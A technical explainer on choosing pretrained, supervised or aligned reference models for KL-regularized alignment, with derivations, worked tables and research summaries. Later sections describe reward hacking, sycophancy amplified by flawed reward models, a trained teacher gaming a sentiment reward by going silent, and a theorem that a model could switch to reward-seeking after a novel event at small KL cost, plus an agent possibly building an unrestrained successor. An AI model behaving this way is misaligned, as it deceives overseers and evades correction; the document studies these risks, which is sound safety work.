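# Choosing the reference model for KL-regularized alignment: pretrained, supervised or already aligned

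## What the reference model is and which models can serve

A language model gives a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Much of post-training relies on a reward, a score for each output that the training tries to raise. The score is nearly always a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and optimizing it too much ruins the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, lists typical symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in extremely wrong answers.

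KL-regularized alignment limits the damage that training can do to a model by penalizing it for departing from a second, fixed model, called the reference model. Most training on human preferences includes this penalty, although Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*, a talk that accompanies the book, that many recent recipes for reasoning and tool use leave it out.

Three kinds of model can serve as the reference. A pretrained model, also called a base model, has been trained only to predict text. A supervised model is a pretrained model trained further on example instructions and answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). An aligned model has also been trained on preferences or a reward, as released chat models have. An aligned reference gives less probability to harmful outputs than the other two, but its outputs are also less varied.

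### The objective and its solution

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence from P to Q, KL(P‖Q), is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. In alignment, P is the model in training and Q is the reference, so each output is weighted by how often the trained model produces it. Suppose the reference gives some output a probability of 0.1. A model that never produces that output, and otherwise copies the reference, has a KL divergence of log(1/0.9), about 0.11. A model that produces only that output has a KL divergence of log 10, about 2.3. The penalty is therefore much smaller for dropping an unlikely output than for specializing in one.

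With r(x,y) for the reward of output y on prompt x, the training looks for the model π that maximizes

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β D_KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The number β is the weight of the penalty, an exchange rate between reward and distance. The best possible model has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β )

The derivation is short. Write the reward as β log exp(r/β) and move it inside the logarithm of the KL term, which gives

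J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets equals Z(x) π*(y|x), by the definition of π*. Substituting it leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β D_KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) )

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". Tilting means multiplying each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

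Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, with reference probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, which sum to Z = 1.98. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, which don't quite sum to one because of rounding.

| Output | Reward | Reference | Tilt, β = 5 | Tilt, β = 1 | Tilt, β = 0.5 |
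|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

At β = 1, the unchanged reference scores 0.40 on the objective, because its average reward is 0.4 and its distance from itself is zero. A model that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but its distance from the reference is 2.30, so it scores −0.30. The tilt scores 0.68, higher than both.

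After the tilt, the odds between any two outputs are the reference's odds times exp(reward difference/β). In the reference, A is seven times as probable as C. If C's reward is higher by 2 and β = 1, those odds are divided by 7.39, and the two outputs end up almost equally probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. An output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, which is why coverage, the probability that the reference gives to the outputs one wants, matters so much in what follows.

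All this holds only when the penalty is D_KL(π ‖ π_ref). *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) instead uses D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), which penalizes a model for giving low probability to outputs the reference produces, and the exponential formula no longer applies. The paper calls this penalty "reverse KL", the name Lambert gives the standard one, so the penalty's formula identifies the direction more reliably than its name.

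### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. This reading is exact, for example, when β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an output is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference's distribution conditional on the output being inoffensive. A score learned from human comparisons is not the logarithm of any such probability, so the term "evidence" fits it more loosely, and β has to set how much the score counts relative to the prior.

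Korbak and colleagues argue that without a KL penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because reward maximization alone gives no value to a spread of answers. With the penalty, the spread comes from the prior.

The Bayesian reading also separates defining a target distribution, by picking a reference, a reward and a β, from approximating it through training or sampling. Either step can go wrong independently of the other. Because the reference is part of the target's definition, a better optimizer cannot fix a bad choice of reference. The theory gives little help with that choice, though. Korbak and colleagues write the prior as a pretrained model and Rafailov and colleagues write it as the supervised model, and the algebra is the same for both. Korbak and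 colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on settings such as hyperparameters.

### How developers make the three candidates

A pretrained model reflects the varied aims of the people who wrote its training text. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good assistant should know about the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

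Supervised fine-tuning continues the imitation of pretraining on a much narrower dataset of prompts paired with good answers. Its loss equals, up to a constant, D_KL(data ‖ model), where the examples are the target. It has no reward and no penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, so it is not a tilt. (One can always define a "reward" afterwards as the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, but nobody chose that reward, and nothing guarantees that it tracks anything people want.) Supervised training can move a model a long way. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues on visual navigation that used absolute directions such as north in training and relative ones such as left in the test. Accuracy under the changed rule fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning, but rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning instead. This is a single task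 with a deliberately difficult test, but it shows that a supervised reference can lose some of what the pretrained model could do.

Preference training, by contrast, approximates a tilt, usually of the supervised model. In reward-model RL, the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a separate network learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to raise that network's score minus the KL penalty, mostly with one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a second learned network, a critic, to judge whether an answer did better than expected. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group, which saves the memory a critic takes up (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM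 Policy Optimization*).

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same target without a reward network or a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues solve the tilt formula for the reward, which gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They put this into the standard model of pairwise choice, where the prompt term cancels. What remains is a classification loss on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

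−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, and the reference appears in the loss. The link to the tilt is weaker during training than this suggests. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), points out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward network with a rule-based check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a run of test cases. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the objective with a reward of 0 or 1 and the usual KL penalty. The tilt then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), relative to every wrong one, so the correct answers keep the proportions they had in the reference.

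In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released a full chain of such models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, with a checkpoint from each stage of training. They started with Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 and applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. The *Olmo 3* (2025) models went through the same three stages, and their developers found that reinforcement learning brought greater gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. Not every stage in such a chain is a tilt. The reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints. Six of the 13, the RL-Zero models, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model.

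Papers use the word "base" differently. In that comparison it means the model before any post-training, but in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which reports on the energy use of the same Olmo 3 family, the "shared base" has already had a round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

### Reference, starting point and proposal

Most recipes use one supervised model in several roles, which obscures that different models could fill them. The reference is the model from which the KL penalty measures distance. The starting point is the model whose weights initialize training. The proposal is the model from which a decoding method draws candidates to improve outputs at inference time without changing the weights.

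Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised model as both the starting point and the reference, and it usually also generated the answers that people compared. When that model is unavailable, they train a substitute reference on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the unknown source of the data. Reward-model RL also conventionally uses the supervised model in both roles. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), alignment almost always uses the initial supervised model as the reference, whereas classical PPO measures each update against the previous version of the model in training. A reference reset falls between the two, because the developer periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. Keeping a reference can also take a lot of compute, since it has to process every sampled answer to supply its probabilities, as *Performance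 Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out.

The starting point does not appear in the formula for π*, so in theory it should not matter. In practice it can, because training stops early and reinforcement learning works only on outputs that the current model already produces. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the initial model, and that the loss of earlier skills closely tracked the KL divergence from that model (R² = 0.96). The starting point thus acts as a weak, unofficial reference even when β is zero. Lambert's lecture includes an example with β = 0, a run on a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model in which the KL divergence from the reference was monitored but not penalized.

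A proposal can differ from the reference without changing the target if the method corrects for the difference. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) weight each candidate by its unnormalized target probability divided by its probability under the proposal, then pick among the candidates in proportion to the weights. In the three-output example, suppose the candidates come from a chat model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The weights at β = 1 are 7.0, 1.81 and 1.23. Multiplying each weight by the chat model's probability gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74 again, so the result is the same tilt of the original reference. When the proposal and target differ a lot, a few rare candidates have most of the weight, and the method needs many samples to find them. Zhao and colleagues call the pretrained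 model the most straightforward proposal, but warn that it may need a large number of samples. Sequential Monte Carlo uses samples more efficiently by weighting unfinished outputs as they grow, copying the promising ones and discarding others.

Best-of-n sampling has no such correction. It draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n = 4 and the example's reference, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34. This distribution resembles a tilt of the reference, but no tilt matches it exactly. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.47. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4. Earlier papers had treated that formula as exact.

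Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so its reference is the model it samples from. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes best-of-n as a function that turns one model into another, typically applied to a model that has already been through alignment training. A developer who keeps a supervised reference throughout training and then deploys the result with best-of-n has therefore optimized twice, the second time with an aligned model as the reference.

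## How much of a reference's harmful output survives a tilt

If a strong enough tilt could suppress harmful outputs from any reference, the lower harm rate of an aligned reference would matter little. The formula for π* shows how much of the difference between references remains at each tilt strength.

### The odds rule

Divide the possible outputs on a prompt into harmful and harmless ones, and write h for the reference's harmful tail, its total probability of harmful outputs. Suppose for now that every harmless output has the same reward s and every harmful output has the reward s − Δ. The tilt multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β)/Z, so the totals for the two classes become

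P*(harmful) = h exp((s − Δ)/β) / Z

P*(harmless) = (1 − h) exp(s/β) / Z

Dividing the first by the second cancels both Z and s:

P*(harmful) / P*(harmless) = [h/(1 − h)] × exp(−Δ/β)

The left side is the odds of harm after the tilt and h/(1 − h) is the odds before it, so the tilt multiplies the odds of harm by exp(−Δ/β). This factor is the same for every reference.

Real rewards vary within each class. To allow for this, let M_harm be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's harmful outputs, weighted by how often the reference produces them, and let M_safe be the same average over its harmless outputs. The same steps then give

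P*(harmful) / P*(harmless) = [h/(1 − h)] × M_harm / M_safe

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent result for the change in probability, which equals h(1 − h)(M_harm − M_safe)/Z. Their β is the strength of the tilt, the inverse of β here. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the proof works for any property that an output either has or lacks.

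Because M_harm and M_safe are averages of exponentials, a few outputs with very high rewards can dominate them. Suppose every harmless output scores 3, while 99% of the harmful ones score 0 and the other 1% score 10, so the average harmful reward is 0.1. At β = 2 the tilt multiplies the odds of harm by 0.55. At β = 1 it multiplies them by 11, because 1% of exp(10) is about 220, while exp(3) is about 20. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only the milder tilt, would expect the stronger tilt to be safer.

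If the reward is unrelated to harm, the ratio is 1 and the reference's harm rate survives unchanged. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) prove this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, assuming that an output's chance of being correct is statistically independent of its chance of being safe. Under this assumption, if the reward only checks mathematics, safety depends entirely on the reference.

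### Three references under the same reward

The table applies the two-class rule to harmful tails of 40% for a pretrained reference, 10% for a supervised one and 0.1% for an aligned one. These values are illustrative, since real rates depend heavily on the prompts.

| Reference | Harmful tail before tilt | After tilt, harmful outputs score lower (Δ/β = 3) | After tilt, harmful outputs score higher (Δ/β = −3) | Reversed gap, in units of β, at which half the outputs are harmful |
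|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 40% | 3.2% | 93% | 0.4 |
| Supervised | 10% | 0.55% | 69% | 2.2 |
| Aligned | 0.1% | 0.005% | 2% | 6.9 |

With Δ/β = 3, the tilt divides the odds of harm by 20 in every row. The pretrained model's odds fall from 0.667 (0.4/0.6) to 0.033, a probability of 3.2%, and the aligned model's odds fall from 0.001 to 0.00005. The pretrained model's odds are 666 times the aligned model's both before and after the tilt.

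To match the aligned reference at Δ/β = 3, the pretrained reference would need Δ/β of about 9.5, an increase of log 666 ≈ 6.5. The supervised reference would need an increase of 4.7.

A developer can get those units by lowering β, but that also amplifies every other difference in reward. With Δ = 3, reaching 9.5 means lowering β from 1 to about 0.32, which increases the effect of a one-point scoring error on the odds between two outputs from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 24. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which staying close to a weak reference limits performance, while a lower β lets the model exploit errors in the reward. The other option is to raise Δ with a separate penalty on harmful outputs, which requires a reliable way to detect them.

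*Safety Instincts* (2025) gives some idea of how actual training compares with the formula. The method rewards a model for confident answers, on the theory that confidence signals safety. In an experiment that varied β, the model withstood 93.6% of attacks at β = 0.01, 98.3% at 0.005 and 99.7% at 0.0001. At the lowest β, scores also fell by 5.6 points on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and by 3.7 on HumanEval, a coding one. Failures fell with β, as the odds rule predicts, but not by as much. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 cut the odds of a failure by a factor of four, and if the rule held exactly, there would have been practically no failures at β = 0.0001. Training probably stopped well short of the ideal tilt, although errors by the judge could also explain some of the remaining 0.3%.

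A developer could also use several references at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution, which replaces the single reference with a weighted geometric mean of the references. If the pretrained and aligned models in the table have equal weight and differ only in how they divide probability between the two classes, the combined reference's harmful tail is 2.5% before the tilt and 0.13% after.

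### When the proxy reward favours harm

All of this assumes that harmful outputs get lower rewards. If their rewards are instead higher by 3β, the tilt multiplies the odds of harm by 20, and the harmful share rises to 93% for the pretrained reference, 69% for the supervised one and 2% for the aligned one. The aligned model stays mostly safe despite this error in the reward, although its harm rate is 20 times what it was.

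Rewards sometimes have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question they used instructions to generate 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. They then applied best-of-n sampling to a supervised model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. These results concern factual errors and flattery, so they don't show how often reward models favour dangerous instructions.

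Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift is close to zero when the reference is nearly certain to behave well, because h(1 − h) is then close to zero. This is the main argument for an aligned reference when the reward is unreliable, but it is limited because the shift also depends on M_harm − M_safe, which grows exponentially as β falls. The last column of the table shows that a reversed gap of 6.9β is enough to make half of the aligned reference's outputs harmful.

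An aligned reference therefore protects against moderate errors in the reward, and only for the kinds of harm that its earlier training made rare. Sycophancy may not be one of them, because in the same experiments a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it came from. The aligned model would then be the worse reference for this behaviour. The table also uses the same gap for all three references, but M_harm and M_safe are averages over each reference's own outputs, so the gap may differ between them. The few harmful outputs left in an aligned model may be the ones that its earlier reward scored highly, in which case a second tilt with a similar reward would lower their probability less than the table shows.

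The repair that Shapira and colleagues propose also depends on the reference. They look for the model closest to π* whose rate of bad behaviour is no higher than the reference's. To get it, they subtract a penalty of β log(M_harm/M_safe) from the reward of each bad output whenever M_harm is larger than M_safe. In the reversed case above, the penalty would bring harm back to the references' original rates of 40%, 10% and 0.1%. The penalty requires a detector for the bad behaviour that stays reliable while a model trains against it, which Shapira and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.

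### Why a tilt cannot remove an output

For any finite reward and any β above zero, exp(r/β) is positive, so multiplying a positive probability by it and dividing by Z leaves a positive result. Only a reward of minus infinity, which amounts to a filter, would make the probability zero. Language models compute next-token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so in principle every output stays possible unless the decoding method cuts off unlikely tokens.

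With Δ/β = 3, a million such prompts would produce about 50 harmful answers from the tilted aligned reference, 5,500 from the supervised one and 32,000 from the pretrained one. Sampling the tilted aligned reference 10,000 times on a single prompt would give a 39% chance of at least one harmful answer. Reducing the rate of harmful answers to one in a million requires a Δ/β of 13.4 for the pretrained reference and 6.9 for the aligned one.

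Reinforcement learning has trouble reducing a very small tail of harmful outputs because it adjusts only the outputs it samples. If it draws 16 answers to each prompt, the aligned model gives at least one harmful answer on about 1.6% of prompts, and the pretrained model does so on nearly all of them. The last factor of 20 in the table is therefore hard to achieve in practice with the aligned reference. DPO can train on written examples of rare outputs, so the model doesn't have to produce them first. However, Raheja and Pochhi note that the reward implied by DPO's loss is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small.

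### Does a small KL from a safe reference guarantee safety?

A trained model that stays close to a safe reference is not necessarily safe. Outputs that are impossible under the reference remain impossible at any finite KL divergence, but protection against merely unlikely outputs depends on how unlikely they were and how large the divergence is. A model that always gives harmful answers must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/h) from a reference that gives them with probability h. That minimum is 0.9 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for the pretrained reference in the table, 2.3 for the supervised one and 6.9 for the aligned one. A 500-token answer that departs from the reference by an average of 0.02 nats per token has a total divergence of 10 nats, which exceeds all three minimums. Raising the rate of harmful answers from the aligned reference's 0.1% to 2% requires only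 0.04 nats. This is why theoretical work such as *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* has to assume separately that no output becomes more than some fixed number of times as probable as it was under the reference.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise a deeper problem. Developers trust the people whose behaviour the reference imitates, but the reference is only a learned approximation of them. Learning makes the KL divergence from the people to the reference small, and the penalty makes the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference small, but neither limits the divergence from the trained model to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action and the reference gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the people to the reference is only 0.01. A trained model that copies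 the reference exactly has zero divergence from it, but it takes the action 1% of the time, so its divergence from the people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized reference that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, another makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts reward-seeking. Its program is longer only by the code that describes the event, the reward and a target value. If that takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis has at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. Data from before the event can't lower this ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. A trained model can therefore wait for the event and switch to near-optimal reward-seeking with a total KL divergence of only about 14 nats, however long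 it continues afterwards. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and they prove that this happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a pretrained model, as the reference. The trained model played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral, and a sentiment classifier rewarded it for positive replies from the student. Training enforced a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of the budget early on to switch to saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. With 10 nats, it moved in the same direction with moderate success. An automated judge preferred the untrained model's transcripts to the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat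 teacher's 84.7% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make routine any behaviour that has a probability of one in 22,000 under the reference, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 of real teachers' conversations consists of silence.

Silence is unhelpful but hardly dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's models are too weak to test the theorem directly. The theorem also assumes a reference that purely imitates, which fits a pretrained or supervised model better than an aligned one. Preference training can make a harmful output much less likely than imitation alone would, and by the log(1/h) rule that raises the KL divergence needed to make the output routine. But it does so reliably only in situations similar to its training data, and the theorem concerns new situations. A harmful tail of 0.1% on a set of test prompts is therefore weak evidence about the tail elsewhere.

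The shape of the reward also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from its reference while being no more useful than that reference. Suppose an output with a reward of a million has a reference probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds 10 to the average reward and about 0.00015 nats to the KL divergence. A bounded reward rules this out, because the tilt can then multiply the odds of harm by at most exp(range/β). The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Producing the best output from their adversarial search 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats and raised the average reward by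 less than 0.03.

The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) trained with a safety instruction in the prompt and measured the KL divergence there. Its analysis shows that weight changes that hardly affect outputs on the training prompts add almost nothing to the penalty, however much they change outputs elsewhere, so a small measured KL does not bound unsafe answers in ordinary chat. This also qualifies the result of Cho and colleagues, because their theorem treats each prompt separately, whereas training on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses to answer dangerous requests. Their models still kept their safety on five benchmarks, which is better evidence for the practice than the theorem is.

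*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, suggests that training methods which limit changes in a model's behaviour make bizarre solutions less likely. A reply argues that the KL penalty mainly keeps sentences natural, and that a model can still reach a blatant exploit through well-written paragraphs. In the LessWrong thread on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that Cohen and colleagues' remedy works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Rewards can extend further than imitation, since a person can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to imitate the steps that led to it.

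Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the reference. Their "pessimistic" reference gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If one plausible hypothesis gives an action 20% and another gives it zero, the reference gives it zero, which an ordinary language model never does. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. With high probability, staying within a given KL of this reference also means staying within that KL of the trusted people's behavior. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this reference for a large model.

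A follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the KL penalty. Its agent usually receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large loss, −L, is possible. In a new situation the agent cannot rule out that loss, so its expected reward falls and a trusted mentor takes over. If L is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause any event that a short program can describe. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required, and the guarantee prevents the event only if the mentors never cause it themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is not computable, that it avoids harmless as well as dangerous novelty, and that it might build a successor without the same restraint.

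## What a narrow reference cannot give back

Good outputs that are rare under the reference need as large a reward advantage to become common as equally rare harmful ones do. If earlier training made a useful answer rare, tilting that model toward higher reward can make the answer common again only if its reward is sufficiently higher than that of the alternatives. If its reward is no higher, the answer stays rare.

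### Two answers with the same reward

A tilt multiplies the reference's odds between two outputs by exp(reward difference/β). If the two rewards are equal, this factor is 1 for any β, so the odds stay the same as under the reference, however strong the penalty is.

Suppose people like two answers equally and the reference gives them 80% and 20%. An accurate reward scores both answers the same, so tilting the reference by that reward keeps the 80/20 split at any β. If the reference is instead a chat model whose earlier training happened to favour the first answer, so that the split is 99/1, tilting keeps that split too. The reward would have to score the second answer higher by 3.2β to get back to 80/20, and by 4.6β to reach an even split, so an accurate reward cannot repair the loss.

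The same holds for two kinds of answer, such as two styles of proof, as long as exp(r/β) has the same average within each kind. Best-of-n sampling also keeps the reference's proportions among outputs with equal rewards, provided it breaks ties at random. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to the penalty with the opposite direction, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π). The best model under that penalty gives each output probability β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they also keep their ratio.

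The rule also preserves variety among answers with equal reward. If the reference spreads its probability over twenty such answers, the aligned model keeps that spread, however strong the tilt toward reward. Exact ties are common only with pass/fail rewards, though, because a learned reward model gives nearly every answer a slightly different score.

### Preference collapse

The ratio rule matters most when the aim is to reflect the spread of human opinion, since then no single answer is best. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analysed this case. They use the standard model of pairwise choice, in which the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂ is exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). At β = 1, the tilted model's share for y₁ within the pair is

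p(y₁) = p_ref(y₁) p_people(y₁) / [ p_ref(y₁) p_people(y₁) + p_ref(y₂) p_people(y₂) ]

The result matches people's preferences only if the reference is evenly split. With the 80/20 reference and a population in which 70% prefer the second answer, the products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the tilted model gives the first answer 63% of the time, although only 30% of people prefer it. With a 99/1 reference it gives the first answer 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where the reference's share is 0 or 1 and so the reward has no effect, preference collapse. They stress that it would occur even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly.

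Xiao and colleagues looked for the extreme case in two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two random answers to each prompt and computing the reference's share for one of them. The shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is the reason. A text's probability falls roughly exponentially with its length, so a short answer can be billions of times as probable as a long one. If they are right, the finding is weaker evidence about opinions than it appears to be. Thousands of different texts can express one opinion, and a model's tendency to express it depends on their total probability, which can't be determined by comparing two texts.

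Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence does not remove the bias, because the reference's probabilities still multiply the result. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose other f-divergences to address a common problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model gets better when given a single attempt but worse when given many. A different divergence may well change how much a model forgets during training, but it cannot change the relative probabilities that the reference gave to equally rewarded answers.

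Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the spread of the model's outputs. The optimal model then gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r), which doesn't depend on the reference. But the reference had also kept the text readable. With the entropy bonus alone, OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text is, was 2,344, against about 7 with the KL penalty. They therefore apply the entropy bonus only to outputs whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and the KL penalty to the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the model's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

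In ordinary training, the reference separates plausible text from gibberish and sets the proportions among plausible texts. Separating out gibberish needs only a rough ranking, which a pretrained model can provide. A narrow reference sets the proportions badly, and with a gate it can also exclude good answers that fall below the threshold.

### The price of a rare good answer

If the rare answer is better than the others, tilting the reference toward higher reward can bring it back. Suppose the reference gives it probability p and all other outputs have the same lower reward. The tilt raises its probability to one half when its reward advantage is β log((1 − p)/p). A method that samples from the reference also has to find the answer, which takes 1/p draws on average.

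| Probability under the reference | Average draws until it appears | Chance of appearing in 16 draws | Reward advantage for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 97% | 1.4β |
| 5% | 20 | 56% | 2.9β |
| 1% | 100 | 15% | 4.6β |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.9β |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.16% | 9.2β |

The number of draws needed to find an answer grows in proportion to its rarity, but the reward advantage it needs grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. If the answer's probability falls from 5% to 0.01%, the search takes 500 times as many draws, while the advantage needed roughly triples.

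GX-Chen and colleagues checked the break-even condition in a small simulation with two good outputs. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the preferred output should change at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained model switched from the more probable output to the higher-reward one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

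Lowering β reduces the KL penalty for favouring answers that are rare under the reference, but it doesn't make those answers easier to find by sampling. With a pass/fail reward worth one point, an answer with 0.01% probability under the reference reaches even odds under the ideal tilt when β is about 0.11. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting, and at that value the ideal tilt would make the answer nearly certain. But if training draws 16 answers to each prompt, the answer would still appear on only about one prompt in 600. This estimate overstates the difficulty when the same behaviour is useful on many prompts, since a model that learns it on one prompt will often use it on others. It is more accurate for a specific answer, such as an unusual proof of one theorem.

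### A penalty without a ceiling

During training, the KL penalty on each sampled output is β log(π/π_ref). If the trained model gives an answer a probability of one half, the penalty is 2.3β when the reference gave it 5%, 8.5β at 0.01% and about 45β at one in 10²⁰. It grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, by Cha and Cho, bases its "low-recall trap" on this. A reference that has lost a behaviour produces few examples of it, and the penalty then discourages the trained model from recovering it. The paper tests the idea on references that had lost rare behaviours through distillation, which trains a small model to copy a larger one.

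The second half of the trap, the KL penalty, depends heavily on β. The penalty has no upper limit, but each tenfold drop in the reference probability adds only 2.3β to it. At β = 0.001, even the answer with a reference probability of one in 10²⁰ has a penalty of only 0.045 points of reward. If the model starts as a copy of its reference, the penalty for the answer is zero at first, because the ratio inside the logarithm is one. At small β, the main obstacle is therefore that the model never samples the answer.

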